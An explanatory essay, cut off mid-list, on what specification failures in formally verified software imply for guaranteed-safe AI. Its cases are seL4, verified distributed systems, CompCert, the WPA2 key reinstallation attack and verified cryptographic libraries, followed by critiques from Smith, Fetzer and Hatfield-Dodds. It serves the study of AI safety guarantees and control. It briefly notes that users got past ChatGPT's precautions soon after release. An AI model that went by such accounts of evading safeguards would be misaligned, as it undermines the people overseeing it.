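# What specification failures in verified software imply for guaranteed-safe AI

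## What does a proof about a system establish, and what does guaranteed-safe AI propose?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system, such as a program, a circuit or a controller, satisfies a specification, which is a precise written statement of what the system must or must not do. A proof covers every input, or every possible run, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use such methods.

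Guaranteed safe (GS) AI is a family of proposals for giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, derived from a mathematical model of the world and a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. Critics of GS AI cite formally verified systems that failed in use even though their proofs were valid. How much these failures count against GS AI depends on what a proof about a system establishes.

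### The form of a verification result

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe a verification tool as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to check. The tool returns "yes", sometimes with a certificate of correctness, or "no", usually with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. With E for the environment assumption, S for the system and P for the property, a positive result has the form

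E, S ⊨ P

The formula means that if E holds, S satisfies P. Wing uses the same notation, with M in place of S. For a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system around it. For a self-driving car, E has to describe traffic, roads, pedestrians and buildings.

The statement is conditional, so when E is false it remains true but implies nothing about how S will behave. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines formal verification as checking a logical specification against a formal description of the system. The result therefore applies to the physical machine only as far as the description fits it.

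A valid proof can therefore be useless. P may be wrong because its writers left out something that people need. E may be false where the system runs. The harm may also arise outside S, in a component or channel that nobody modelled. All three are specification failures. Researchers have long known of this danger. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on automating verification, argues that whether verification is finished comes down to whether engineers have written enough properties, and the right ones. It adds that people usually build the environment model by hand, and that errors in it can hide bugs.

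### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Suppose a team wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and writes the specification "the output is in order". A routine that always returns the empty list meets this specification. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, and *Sort*, a textbook chapter written for the proof assistant Coq, includes it in the first clause of its definition of a sorted list. The correctness proof is trivial and valid. Testing against the same specification would not expose the problem, since every test would pass.

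The repair is to require also that the output be a rearrangement of the input. A routine f is then correct if, for every list a,

Permutation(a, f(a)) and sorted(f(a))

For the input [3, 1, 2], the empty list now fails and only [1, 2, 3] passes. Both conditions are necessary, because a routine that returns its input unchanged satisfies the rearrangement condition. That condition also has to count repeats. If it required only that the same numbers appear, a routine could turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and pass. The repaired specification still doesn't limit time or memory, so a routine could satisfy it and take a century to sort ten numbers.

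The same program contains a small example of a false environment assumption. Insertion sort relies on a helper routine that takes a list already in order and inserts a new number in front of the first element at least as large. The lemma about this helper is that if the list is in order, the result is too. Given the number 7 and the list [9, 2], the helper stops at the first element, because 7 is smaller than 9, and returns [7, 9, 2]. This result is out of order, but the lemma remains true because it covers only lists that start in order. Insertion sort always meets that condition because it builds its list up from an empty one, but a programmer who reuses the helper elsewhere has to ensure that the list is in order.

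### Validation and the trusted base

The proof did not supply the missing half of the sorting specification. Somebody had to notice that people who sort a list want the result to contain the same numbers as the original. Checking that a specification expresses what people need is called validation, as distinct from verification, which checks that a system meets the specification. *Sort* says that nobody can prove that a specification is the right one, because the requirement begins as an informal idea in someone's mind. The chapter quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means."

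As a partial remedy, the chapter states the specification in two ways and has students prove them equivalent. One definition of "in order" compares neighbours in the list, and another compares every pair of positions. The exercise catches mistakes in how a definition is written, but it would not have caught the missing rearrangement condition, because both definitions accept the empty list. E needs validation as much as P does. Wing observes that a verifier has to assume that both are "correct", and that verification may lead people to revise either one.

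Every proof also has a trusted base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold but is not itself proved. A well-documented example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor. The team that verified seL4 proved that its C code matches a formal specification. They initially assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management, and hardware were correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the hardware assumption is that nobody has tampered with the machine, that it runs within its operating conditions, and that it behaves as the formal model predicts.

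A trusted base can shrink, as seL4's has. An automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output at moderate optimisation levels, so users need not trust the compiler or the linker, the program that joins compiled pieces together. Faults may remain in the hand-written assembly, the start-up code and the handling of caches and address translation, which people have reviewed by hand. Some of a trusted base may be stated in E, as seL4's assumptions about the machine interface are, but other parts, such as the program that checks the proof, usually appear nowhere in the theorem.

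The kernel's security theorems also depend on how it is configured. According to the seL4 documentation, integrity holds only if isolated components have no write access to each other, and confidentiality holds between the scheduler's security domains but not between arbitrary threads (separate strands of execution). An engineer who assumed confidentiality between any two threads would be relying on an unproved property.

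### The three components of guaranteed safe AI

A kernel's environment is mostly a processor with published behaviour. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) identifies the environment as perhaps the main difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying AI. Engineers define the correctness of ordinary software against a fixed, known machine model, while AI systems, especially robots, act in surroundings that their designers know only in part. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible to list even the variables that matter, let alone everything that could happen. Any proposal to verify AI has to supply something for E, the environment.

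In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) put a world model there. Two of the paper's seventeen authors, Seshia and Wing, had already written about how hard E and P are to get right for AI. The paper starts from the limits of testing, which may miss serious failures and cannot bound how many remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day of release.

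The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the safety specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Guaranteed-safe AI includes a world model because, without one, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether a chatbot's reply contains an item from a forbidden list. Whether a piece of advice leads to an injury depends on facts outside the chatbot, so a specification about outcomes needs a description of those facts.

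Definition 3.1 of the paper calls an AI system guaranteed safe if it carries a quantitative safety guarantee that one or more world models, one or more safety specifications and a verifier jointly produce, subject to three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier delivers a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof certificate, a probabilistic bound and an asymptotic guarantee all qualify, as does comparable assurance.
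3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that bears on the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of allowing too much.

A verifier can establish only criterion 2. The other two require validation, because P must express what society accepts and E must omit nothing relevant. A system could have a flawless proof and still not meet the definition because its world model missed an effect. This protects the definition from counterexamples, but it also means that nobody can tell from the proof alone whether a system meets it.

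One of the paper's worked examples concerns machines that synthesise DNA and similar molecules to order. The table sets it beside the general form.

| Verification result | GS AI | Screening of synthesis orders |
|---|---|---|
| P, the property | Safety specification | Reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxic substances; accept those useful to health |
| E, the environment assumption | World model | How molecular structure relates to disease |
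| S, the system | The AI together with the hardware and software around it | A "bioengineering agent" that judges each sequence |
| The proof | The verifier's guarantee | The risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound |

The guarantee in the right-hand column could be valid but useless for the reasons already given. The specification might omit a class of dangerous substance. The model of disease might lack a mechanism that biologists have not yet discovered. Or a customer might order harmless-looking fragments and join them in a private laboratory, which is outside S.

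The boundary of S is fairly flexible. Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how developers built the AI and whether anyone can interpret its inner workings. The verifier may establish something about the AI itself, or only about each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues also use "safety" more broadly than formal-methods researchers do. In the strict formal-methods sense, a property is a safety property only if every violation shows up at some finite point in a run.

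### How strong the guarantee is, and what it is relative to

The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system will meet the specification for all inputs. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where nobody can find a proof, or nobody can formally define the undesirable behaviour, the paper also accepts an estimate of an upper bound on the probability of harm, provided the estimate converges as computing power grows.

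A sound bound of one in a million means that, within the model, the probability is no higher than that. An estimate of one in a million may be too low when somebody acts on it, because it is guaranteed to converge only in the long run. The paper ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check), and calls for level 8 or above for strong guarantees. At level 8, operators can stop after a finite time and know how much of the space of possibilities they have left uncovered. Methods that would cover every input only if they ran forever are at levels 6 and 7, yet criterion 2 allows an "asymptotic guarantee". The label "guaranteed safe" therefore covers assurances of very different strength.

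All of these guarantees are relative to the world model. The paper's formal appendix represents the AI as a policy π, which picks actions based on past observations, and the world model as a function m, which takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The safety specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, m), and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. A GS AI system is a combination ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ for which V(π, m) lies in a permissible range. Neither ψ nor V takes the real world as an input, so even a proof that the probability of failure is zero concerns only failure in m.

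Applying a proof about m to the world takes a further judgement, for which Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose there is reason to believe that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If the verifier proves that a policy satisfies the specification in the model, people should expect it to do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, and about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from a proof inside the model.

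### The stronger proposal of 2023

Before this framework, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed a bolder version in *Provably safe systems*, calling it "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). In their plan, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets certain specifications. Special hardware would run only this code. Similar secure devices would guard drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories, and check compliance with formal rules before any physical action.

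Tegmark and Omohundro expect that deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Networks would learn, and other tools would extract what they had learned. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network learned to add binary numbers, an automated method turned the result into Python code, and the researchers proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds all numbers correctly.

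Humans would need to understand only the specifications and the proof checker, not the proofs themselves. The checker is part of the trusted base but can be a few hundred lines of code, so the main human task would be specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep that task, with AI assistance. They concede that a requirement such as "Don't harm humans" has not yet been formalized, but argue that meeting easier ones, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, would already be very valuable.

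Their argument for "only path" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in all models has a proof. If a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, they reason, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This reasoning concerns the property as written. A proof would rule out every violation of P, given E and S, but whether it rules out every harm depends on validation, which the theorem does not cover.

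The 2024 paper claims less. In his talk Tegmark asks for harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, whereas a bound on probability satisfies the paper's Definition 3.1. The paper also permits neural networks in operation. It presents GS AI as part of a portfolio alongside testing and interpretability research, and concedes that GS AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote the paper, and their own earlier design appears in it as one option among several. It calls world models built up from basic physics "very ambitious" and adds that even perfect physical laws would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, since that depends on facts about human cells. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) follows the milder version. Under "Guaranteed safety by design" it lists programmes that aim for systems that meet their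 specification either with certainty or with a guaranteed probability, and it describes suitable world models as still challenging to construct.

If a system's makers had certified it as physically incapable of harm, a single harmful act caused by a specification failure would refute the certificate. One such act would not necessarily refute a bound on the probability of harm, but the bound is valid for the real world only if whoever calculated it allowed for the chance that the specification or the world model was wrong.

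## How have formally verified systems failed?

Allowing for errors in a specification or world model requires some idea of how often proofs about real systems have left gaps, and where. The evidence is thin, consisting mainly of one close study of three verified distributed systems, one large test of compilers that included a verified one, a few well-documented cases, and a dispute over verified cryptography that began in early 2026.

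### Where a failure can lie

A specification failure is a fault in the property that was proved, in an assumption about the environment, or in the unverified parts of the surrounding system. The tools that check the proof can also be faulty. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, lists them as a separate part of the trusted base. A fault in any of these four places could make the sorting routine fail.

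| Place | What goes wrong | In the sorting routine |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The specification omits or misstates something people need | "The output is in order" admits the empty list |
| Environment assumption | A condition that the proof takes as given is false where the system runs | The helper routine receives a list that is out of order |
| Unproved surroundings | Code next to the proved part has a bug | The display program drops the last number of a correct result |
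| Proof tools | A tool reports a proof that does not exist | The prover crashes and the build script reports success |

A fault in the proof tools leaves users with the same false confidence as a specification failure, but strictly it is a different kind of failure because no valid proof exists.

Environment assumptions and the unproved surroundings overlap as sources of failure, because proved code always assumes something about the code next to it, and a bug there also makes an assumption false. A workable rule is to classify a failure by its repair. The failure lies in the surroundings if engineers can correct the neighbouring code and leave the proof unchanged, and in an environment assumption if they have to change the proof's description of the machine, the network or the attacker.

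### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, each between 20,000 and 54,000 lines long. A distributed system runs on several servers that hold copies of the same data. The hard part is keeping the copies consistent when servers crash or messages are lost. IronFleet uses Paxos and Verdi uses Raft, protocols by which servers agree on a single order of operations. Chapar offers a weaker guarantee, causal consistency, under which any client that sees an effect can also see its cause.

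The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation, listed the assumptions they found, and hypothesized about what might break them. They also ran the systems under a fuzzer, a program that produces unexpected conditions. It duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious operating-system errors. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked for bugs already known from unverified systems. The work took more than eight months and included a search for protocol errors.

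They found 16 bugs, and the developers confirmed every problem that the researchers reported to them.

| System | Property | Unproved surroundings | Proof tools | Proved protocol logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 11 | 3 | 0 |

Eleven of the bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim could handle a client request only if it arrived in one piece, so the server crashed when the network split a request. Verdi also erased the old snapshot of its data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between could lose data. Chapar accepted duplicate packets and applied the old update again. A client could then read a reply while the request that prompted it was missing, which causal consistency forbids.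 Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

One of Verdi's eight bugs fits the category badly. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind was catching up, a function on the leading server called itself until it ran out of stack memory, which crashed the leading server. Verdi's tools had generated that function from verified code. The proof did not cover memory use, so in effect it assumed an unlimited stack. Under the repair rule this is a false environment assumption, and Fonseca and colleagues expected the bug to be hard to fix for that reason.

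The two property bugs, by contrast, did not make the existing servers misbehave. IronFleet's specification did not require a repeated request to take effect only once, which matters because clients resend requests when a reply gets lost. IronFleet's code met this requirement anyway, but when the researchers switched that part off by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but did not regard it as a bug. They said that they had known about it and that linearizability, the consistency guarantee they had proved, did not include this requirement as they understood the term. In Chapar, an example client contained a check that repeated a condition the program had just tested, so the check could never fail. The study found no case in which a wrong specification caused a failure in operation, but in these two it would have let one through.

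The tool bugs show how verification can fail completely without anyone noticing. IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash on starting. The verifier printed its usual summary followed by a message about the crash, but the build program stopped reading after the summary. It therefore reported every program as verified and built it, even if the program asserted a falsehood. Because of a separate bug, interrupting verification on Linux or macOS produced a report that the files had passed. None of the tool bugs were in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

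The zero in the last column is mild evidence that the proofs helped. Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in wide use or development (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because most of these systems are large products with many more features than the verified prototypes. Protocol bugs were only about 2 per cent of the total, and at that rate the verified systems' 16 bugs would probably include none. But 390 of the 555 were in storage and management tools, which the prototypes mostly lack. Among bugs in communication, recovery, logging and the protocols, 12 of 58, or about a fifth, were protocol bugs. At that rate, one would expect about two among the 11 bugs in the verified systems' running code, but there were none. The long,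 targeted search that found no protocol bugs is better evidence that the proofs helped.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. One mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary code, but a programmer's mistake in a proved component can break a proved property only if the specification or the verifier also has a fault that hides that mistake.

The finding that bugs cluster at the interface is less certain, because the researchers mostly looked there. They excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, and acknowledge that their results may under-represent bugs in other parts of the trusted base.

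### CompCert and its unverified competitors

Six years earlier, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, had run the same tests on a verified compiler and its unverified competitors. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generates random valid C programs. A valid program should behave the same way whichever compiler translates it, so when the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid inputs and silently produced wrong code on others.

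One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had used the proof assistant Coq to prove that its transformations preserve the meaning of a program. Fonseca and colleagues attribute 11 of the bugs to CompCert. A compiler's front end reads the source, its middle end rearranges the program to run faster, and its back end writes out instructions. In a passage reproduced in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), Yang and colleagues report that CompCert had none of the middle-end bugs they had found in every other compiler. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing.

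Later work on CompCert shows the same pattern. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), none of the known problems were in the verified parts, and most were in the last step of the back end, which expands and prints assembly instructions. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) describes two different kinds of failure. CompCert printed the parts of one rarely used instruction in the wrong order, which was a bug in the unproved code around the verified parts. For two other instructions, the formal description omitted that they overwrite certain registers (the processor's small working stores), so the proof was valid but relied on a false assumption about the environment.

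Claims about the size of the advantage vary. The 2022 paper puts CompCert's bug count many orders of magnitude below that of usual compilers. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), which describes CompCert's use in control systems for nuclear plants, makes a similar claim based on tests with generated code. The 2011 figures show a much smaller gap. If about 325 bugs were spread across 11 compilers, the average was about 30 per compiler, compared with 11 in CompCert. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the proof, because CompCert's 11 bugs included faults in unproved parts and the mainstream compilers contain far more code. The nuclear platform's developers use no CompCert extension that lacks a correctness proof.

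### Key reinstallation in WPA2

The Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 failed because its proofs left out a necessary property. When a device joins a protected network, it and the access point exchange four messages, known as the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that this key stays secret and that each side is who it claims to be. They had also proved the encryption protocol secure. For more than a decade, the only published attack on this part of WPA2 was guessing the password. Then *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) presented an attack that could read encrypted traffic but contradicted neither proof.

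The device installs the key when it receives the third message. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point resends the third message if it gets no answer. The device then installs the same key again. Each installation resets a counter that supplies the nonce, a number meant to be used only once with a given key. An attacker within radio range can force a reinstallation by blocking the device's answer.

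Repeated nonces are dangerous because the encryption turns the key and the nonce into a stream of bits, k, and combines it with the message. If two messages m₁ and m₂ use the same nonce, their encrypted forms are

c₁ = m₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = m₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = m₁ ⊕ m₂

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. The key stream has dropped out. An attacker who knows or can guess m₁, which is often easy because much network traffic is predictable, can work out m₂ without ever learning the key. Some Linux and Android devices were worse off. Following a remark in the Wi-Fi standard, they had already cleared the key from memory, and on the second installation they installed a key consisting entirely of zeros.

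The models behind the handshake proof did not cover key installation, so the specification did not require a device to install each key only once, and devices that followed the standard faithfully were vulnerable. If one starts from the encryption proof instead, the same failure is a false assumption about the environment, because that proof assumed that nonces do not repeat. Vanhoef's own diagnosis was that nobody had proved the handshake and encryption secure in combination.

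Formal methods could handle the missing property once somebody knew about it. Researchers later built a model of WPA2 in which an attacker can exploit repeated nonces. The attack appeared in the model, and they proved that certain countermeasures prevent it. Vanhoef had found the gap without formal methods, while rereading the Wi-Fi code of the OpenBSD operating system to finish a different paper. He came to the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if the program called it twice.

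### Timing leaks outside the seL4 proof

The seL4 kernel's confidentiality theorem, that secrets do not leak between security domains, depends on a false assumption about the environment. It assumes that the formal hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow, but seL4's developers acknowledge in their published list of proof assumptions that it does not. The theorem covers storage channels inside the kernel, in which one program leaves a trace in stored data that another can read. It does not cover timing channels because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the verification has no concept of time.

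A typical timing channel uses the cache, a small, fast memory that programs on the same processor share. A spying program fills part of the cache with its own data, waits while another program, the victim, runs, and then times its own accesses to that data. A slow access means that the victim has pushed out the spy's data, which reveals which part of memory the victim used. If the victim's accesses depend on a secret, the timings reveal something about the secret, even though the kernel meets its specification.

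*Time Protection* (Ge, 2018) proposed a remedy for timing channels and built it into a version of seL4. The kernel divides the larger caches between programs and clears the processor's internal state whenever it switches programs. It also makes every switch take a fixed time, because the duration of the clearing could carry information (Sison, 2026, *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*). But according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), the processors of the time lacked the mechanisms an operating system would need to close the channels completely, even when programs were not allowed to communicate at all.

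Sison's group has since moved the mechanisms to RISC-V, an open processor design, with added hardware support. The proof is harder, and Sison was still presenting work towards the full version in June 2026, about eight years after Ge's prototype. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) describes one missing step, which is to show that the kernel's C code uses only memory addresses in the permitted partition, given that an intermediate version of the kernel does.

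The list of assumptions also shows users what they still have to do. Some devices write to memory without going through the processor and could overwrite the kernel, so the theorems apply to a machine with such devices only if somebody has verified their drivers. An engineer who reads the list can verify those drivers or put a sensitive program on a separate processor. WPA2's users had no comparable warning, because nobody had noticed the gap.

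### The dispute over verified cryptography

The newest evidence comes from widely used software. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries from the company Cryspen that rely on formal verification. Nine were in unverified code. One of these, a mismatch in byte order between versions of the code for different processors, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another allowed a counter to overflow, so that a nonce could be reused, the same hazard as in WPA2. Nine in 13 is almost the same proportion as the 11 in 16 that Fonseca and colleagues found in the shim layer, although neither set is a random sample.

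By April 2026 Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, had counted 16 vulnerabilities across six projects. *The Verification Facade* (Symbolic Software, 2026) sorts them into bugs in unverified wrappers, wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms (axioms are statements that a proof tool accepts without proof). A companion paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), examines hax, the tool that translates these libraries from the programming language Rust into F*, the language used for the proofs. Kobeissi argues that the translation can distort behaviour that matters for security. If he is right, a valid proof may apply to a program slightly different from the one that runs.

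Cryspen wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code, a claim that Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) disputes. The firms disagree partly about what "verified code" means. Hardly anything could count as a bug in code that has a valid proof against the right specification, but if the term covers any code that the developer has described as verified, a wrong specification or a false proof is enough to refute Cryspen's claim. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) also reports that HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source, has had several bugs in nine years of use. Both firms have a stake in the outcome, so the individual bugs, which outsiders can check in the code, are better evidence than either firm's summary.

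Programs verified with the help of AI systems are starting to show a similar pattern. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports defects in specifications and trusted code. *Formally Verified Code* (Bowne and Spindler, 2026) mentions two bugs in a compression library, both outside the verified part.

### Why there is no failure rate

Nobody keeps a census of verified systems, so we don't know what fraction of them fail or how often. People could also dispute which systems to count, because they use "verified" to mean different things. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick points out that people call a program verified whether they have shown only that it never divides by zero or that all its behaviour matches a full specification. She warns seL4's users that "verified" does not mean "no bugs".

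We know about these cases because somebody chose to look or because the failure became famous. This selection makes verified systems look worse than they are, since nobody writes a paper about a system that works for years without incident. Undiscovered gaps make them look better than they are. WPA2, for example, would have counted as a success in 2016, before its gap was discovered. We would learn more from deliberate attacks than from waiting for accidents. Red teams have attacked verified aircraft software, but there have been too few such tests to estimate a failure rate.

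Measuring a rate requires a defined set of cases chosen before anyone knows the results. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) uses such a set for a narrower question. It selected 73 pieces of code with publicly recorded memory errors from four operating systems for small devices, then tested whether proofs about each piece would expose the errors. Such a study can measure how often proofs catch known defects, but not how often a proved system fails because its specification omitted something nobody has thought of.

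Several of the best-known software failures were not failures of formally verified systems. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute into its flight after its guidance software tried to store a number in a format too small to hold it. The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path never produced such a large number. Nobody had given it a full formal proof, so the loss shows a bad requirement and careless reuse rather than the failure of a verified system. A proof that assumed Ariane 4's flight path would have missed the error, whereas one that assumed Ariane 5's would probably have exposed it. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) uses a failure of this kind to argue for formal verification, citing the court judgment on Horizon, the British Post Office's faulty accounting system.

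A verified design with unverified code is easy to mistake for a verified system. Raft has a formal specification, but most programmers who implement it write their code by hand and prove nothing about it. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, describes bugs in such programs in *finding bugs in raft implementations* and traces them to the step from specification to code. A proof of the code might have prevented them. WPA2 is a borderline case, since its proofs also covered a design and not any device's software. It counts as a failure of a verified system because the flaw was in the design itself, so even a device whose code matched the design perfectly would have been open to attack.

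## How do critics argue from those failures to AI?

Critics of formal verification made their main argument decades before anyone attacked WPA2 or ran a fuzzer on a verified server. They argued that a proof is about a model of a system and its surroundings, and that the proof doesn't show that the model is correct. Critics of GS AI have adopted this argument and added evidence about how hard the relevant parts of the world are to model.

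### Smith and the moonrise at Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet attack. Its radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that a proof of the station's program would have prevented the false alarm. The program had worked as its designers intended, but their model of the sky left out the moon, and a specification based on the same model would probably have left it out too.

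Smith places a model between a computer program and the world. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program corresponds to a model, but he knew of no theory of how a model corresponds to the world. A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the model, so the proof doesn't check the model against the world. He wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

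One of his examples resembles the sorting routine that returns nothing. A specification for a factoring program asks for two numbers whose product is the input. A program that returns 1 and 14 when given 14 satisfies it. If the specification also forbids 1 as a factor, the program can still satisfy it by returning −1 and −14.

A refrigerator illustrates the same difficulty with the environment. It could meet a contract that requires an inside temperature between 3 and 6 °C and still fire projectiles when somebody opens the door. A working refrigerator could also violate the contract because its owner put a running toaster inside or unplugged it. To avoid this, the contract would have to describe proper use, but its writers could never list every condition they take for granted.

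Human operators make the environment even harder to describe. According to Smith, designers often respond by specifying what a system does relative to its operators' actions. This leads them towards requirements such as "raise the voltage on this wire" instead of the one that matters, which is to launch a missile only if the attack is real. GS AI uses a world model to try to express the second kind of requirement, so it depends on the relation between model and world, for which Smith could find no theory.

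He also mentioned a practical limit on program size. In 1985 verification could handle programs of up to several hundred lines, while planners expected the Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed American missile shield, to need at least ten million. Researchers have since verified a single cryptographic library with 245,000 lines of source code. But longer proofs have not closed the gap between model and world, because they take the model as given, just as short ones do.

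### Fetzer's claim of impossibility

The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification* (1988), claiming that completely reliable verification of program performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a program running on a machine is a physical cause, and people can learn its effects only by observation, which never gives certainty.

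Fetzer's article provoked widespread protest. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, readers objected that program verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer had some grounds for thinking that it had. C. A. R. Hoare, one of the field's founders, had written that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. The logician Barwise quoted this in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* in 1989. A reader then pointed out that the quotation left out four of Hoare's words, "in any given environment". With those words restored, the claim is conditional, with the form E, S ⊨ P. Barwise replied that it was still ambiguous, since "environment" can mean a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

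Barwise thought Fetzer had found a limit of all applied mathematics, not one specific to programs. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits, and engineers have good evidence that their models of computers fit, because people designed the computers. He was less hopeful about what he called computer system correctness, meaning that the whole system does its intended job among its users. Proving that requires a model of the surroundings and of the users' beliefs, desires and abilities. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. GS AI aims for this harder kind of correctness.

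Later writers have narrowed Fetzer's claim. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that the claim refutes only someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 team still tests code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that the proof does not cover, and running times. They even test verified code to check that its interface is the one they intended, which is a form of validation. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, points out that a one-step proof shows that any real program meets a specification logically equivalent to "true". This shows that Fetzer's "impossible" was too strong, but only for a specification that requires nothing. Fetzer was right that no proof gives certainty about a physical machine, and his opponents mostly accepted this.

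### The case against GS AI

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds applies the older argument to GS AI. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with around a million users, and supports formal verification as one method among several. He describes a chain of four links: a property, which should always or never be true; a specification, which describes what the system does; an implementation, which does it; and reality. For a self-driving car, the property might be that it never hits a pedestrian, and the specification might be a set of braking rules. A proof can show that the rules prevent collisions in a model of the road and that the code follows the rules, but whether the car stops on black ice depends on the last link, reality.

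Hatfield-Dodds argues that GS AI moves this problem into the world model rather than solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather people did threat modelling directly, by asking what could go wrong and why they expect it would or wouldn't.

He is right that the verifier doesn't help check the world model. Still, moving the problem into a separate world model can make it easier. Biologists could inspect a model of disease without understanding the AI, and several AI systems could share it. Threat modelling also depends on beliefs about the world, and it usually doesn't bound the risk.

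Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a neural network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Treating its rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the task, but the conclusions would not apply to the network that actually runs. This objection is serious for proofs about the network itself, but weaker against the version of GS AI in which the verifier checks each output before it takes effect.

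The practical case against GS AI consists of five limitations that critics expect to hold in the near term:

1. Nobody will obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, proofs will cover rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.
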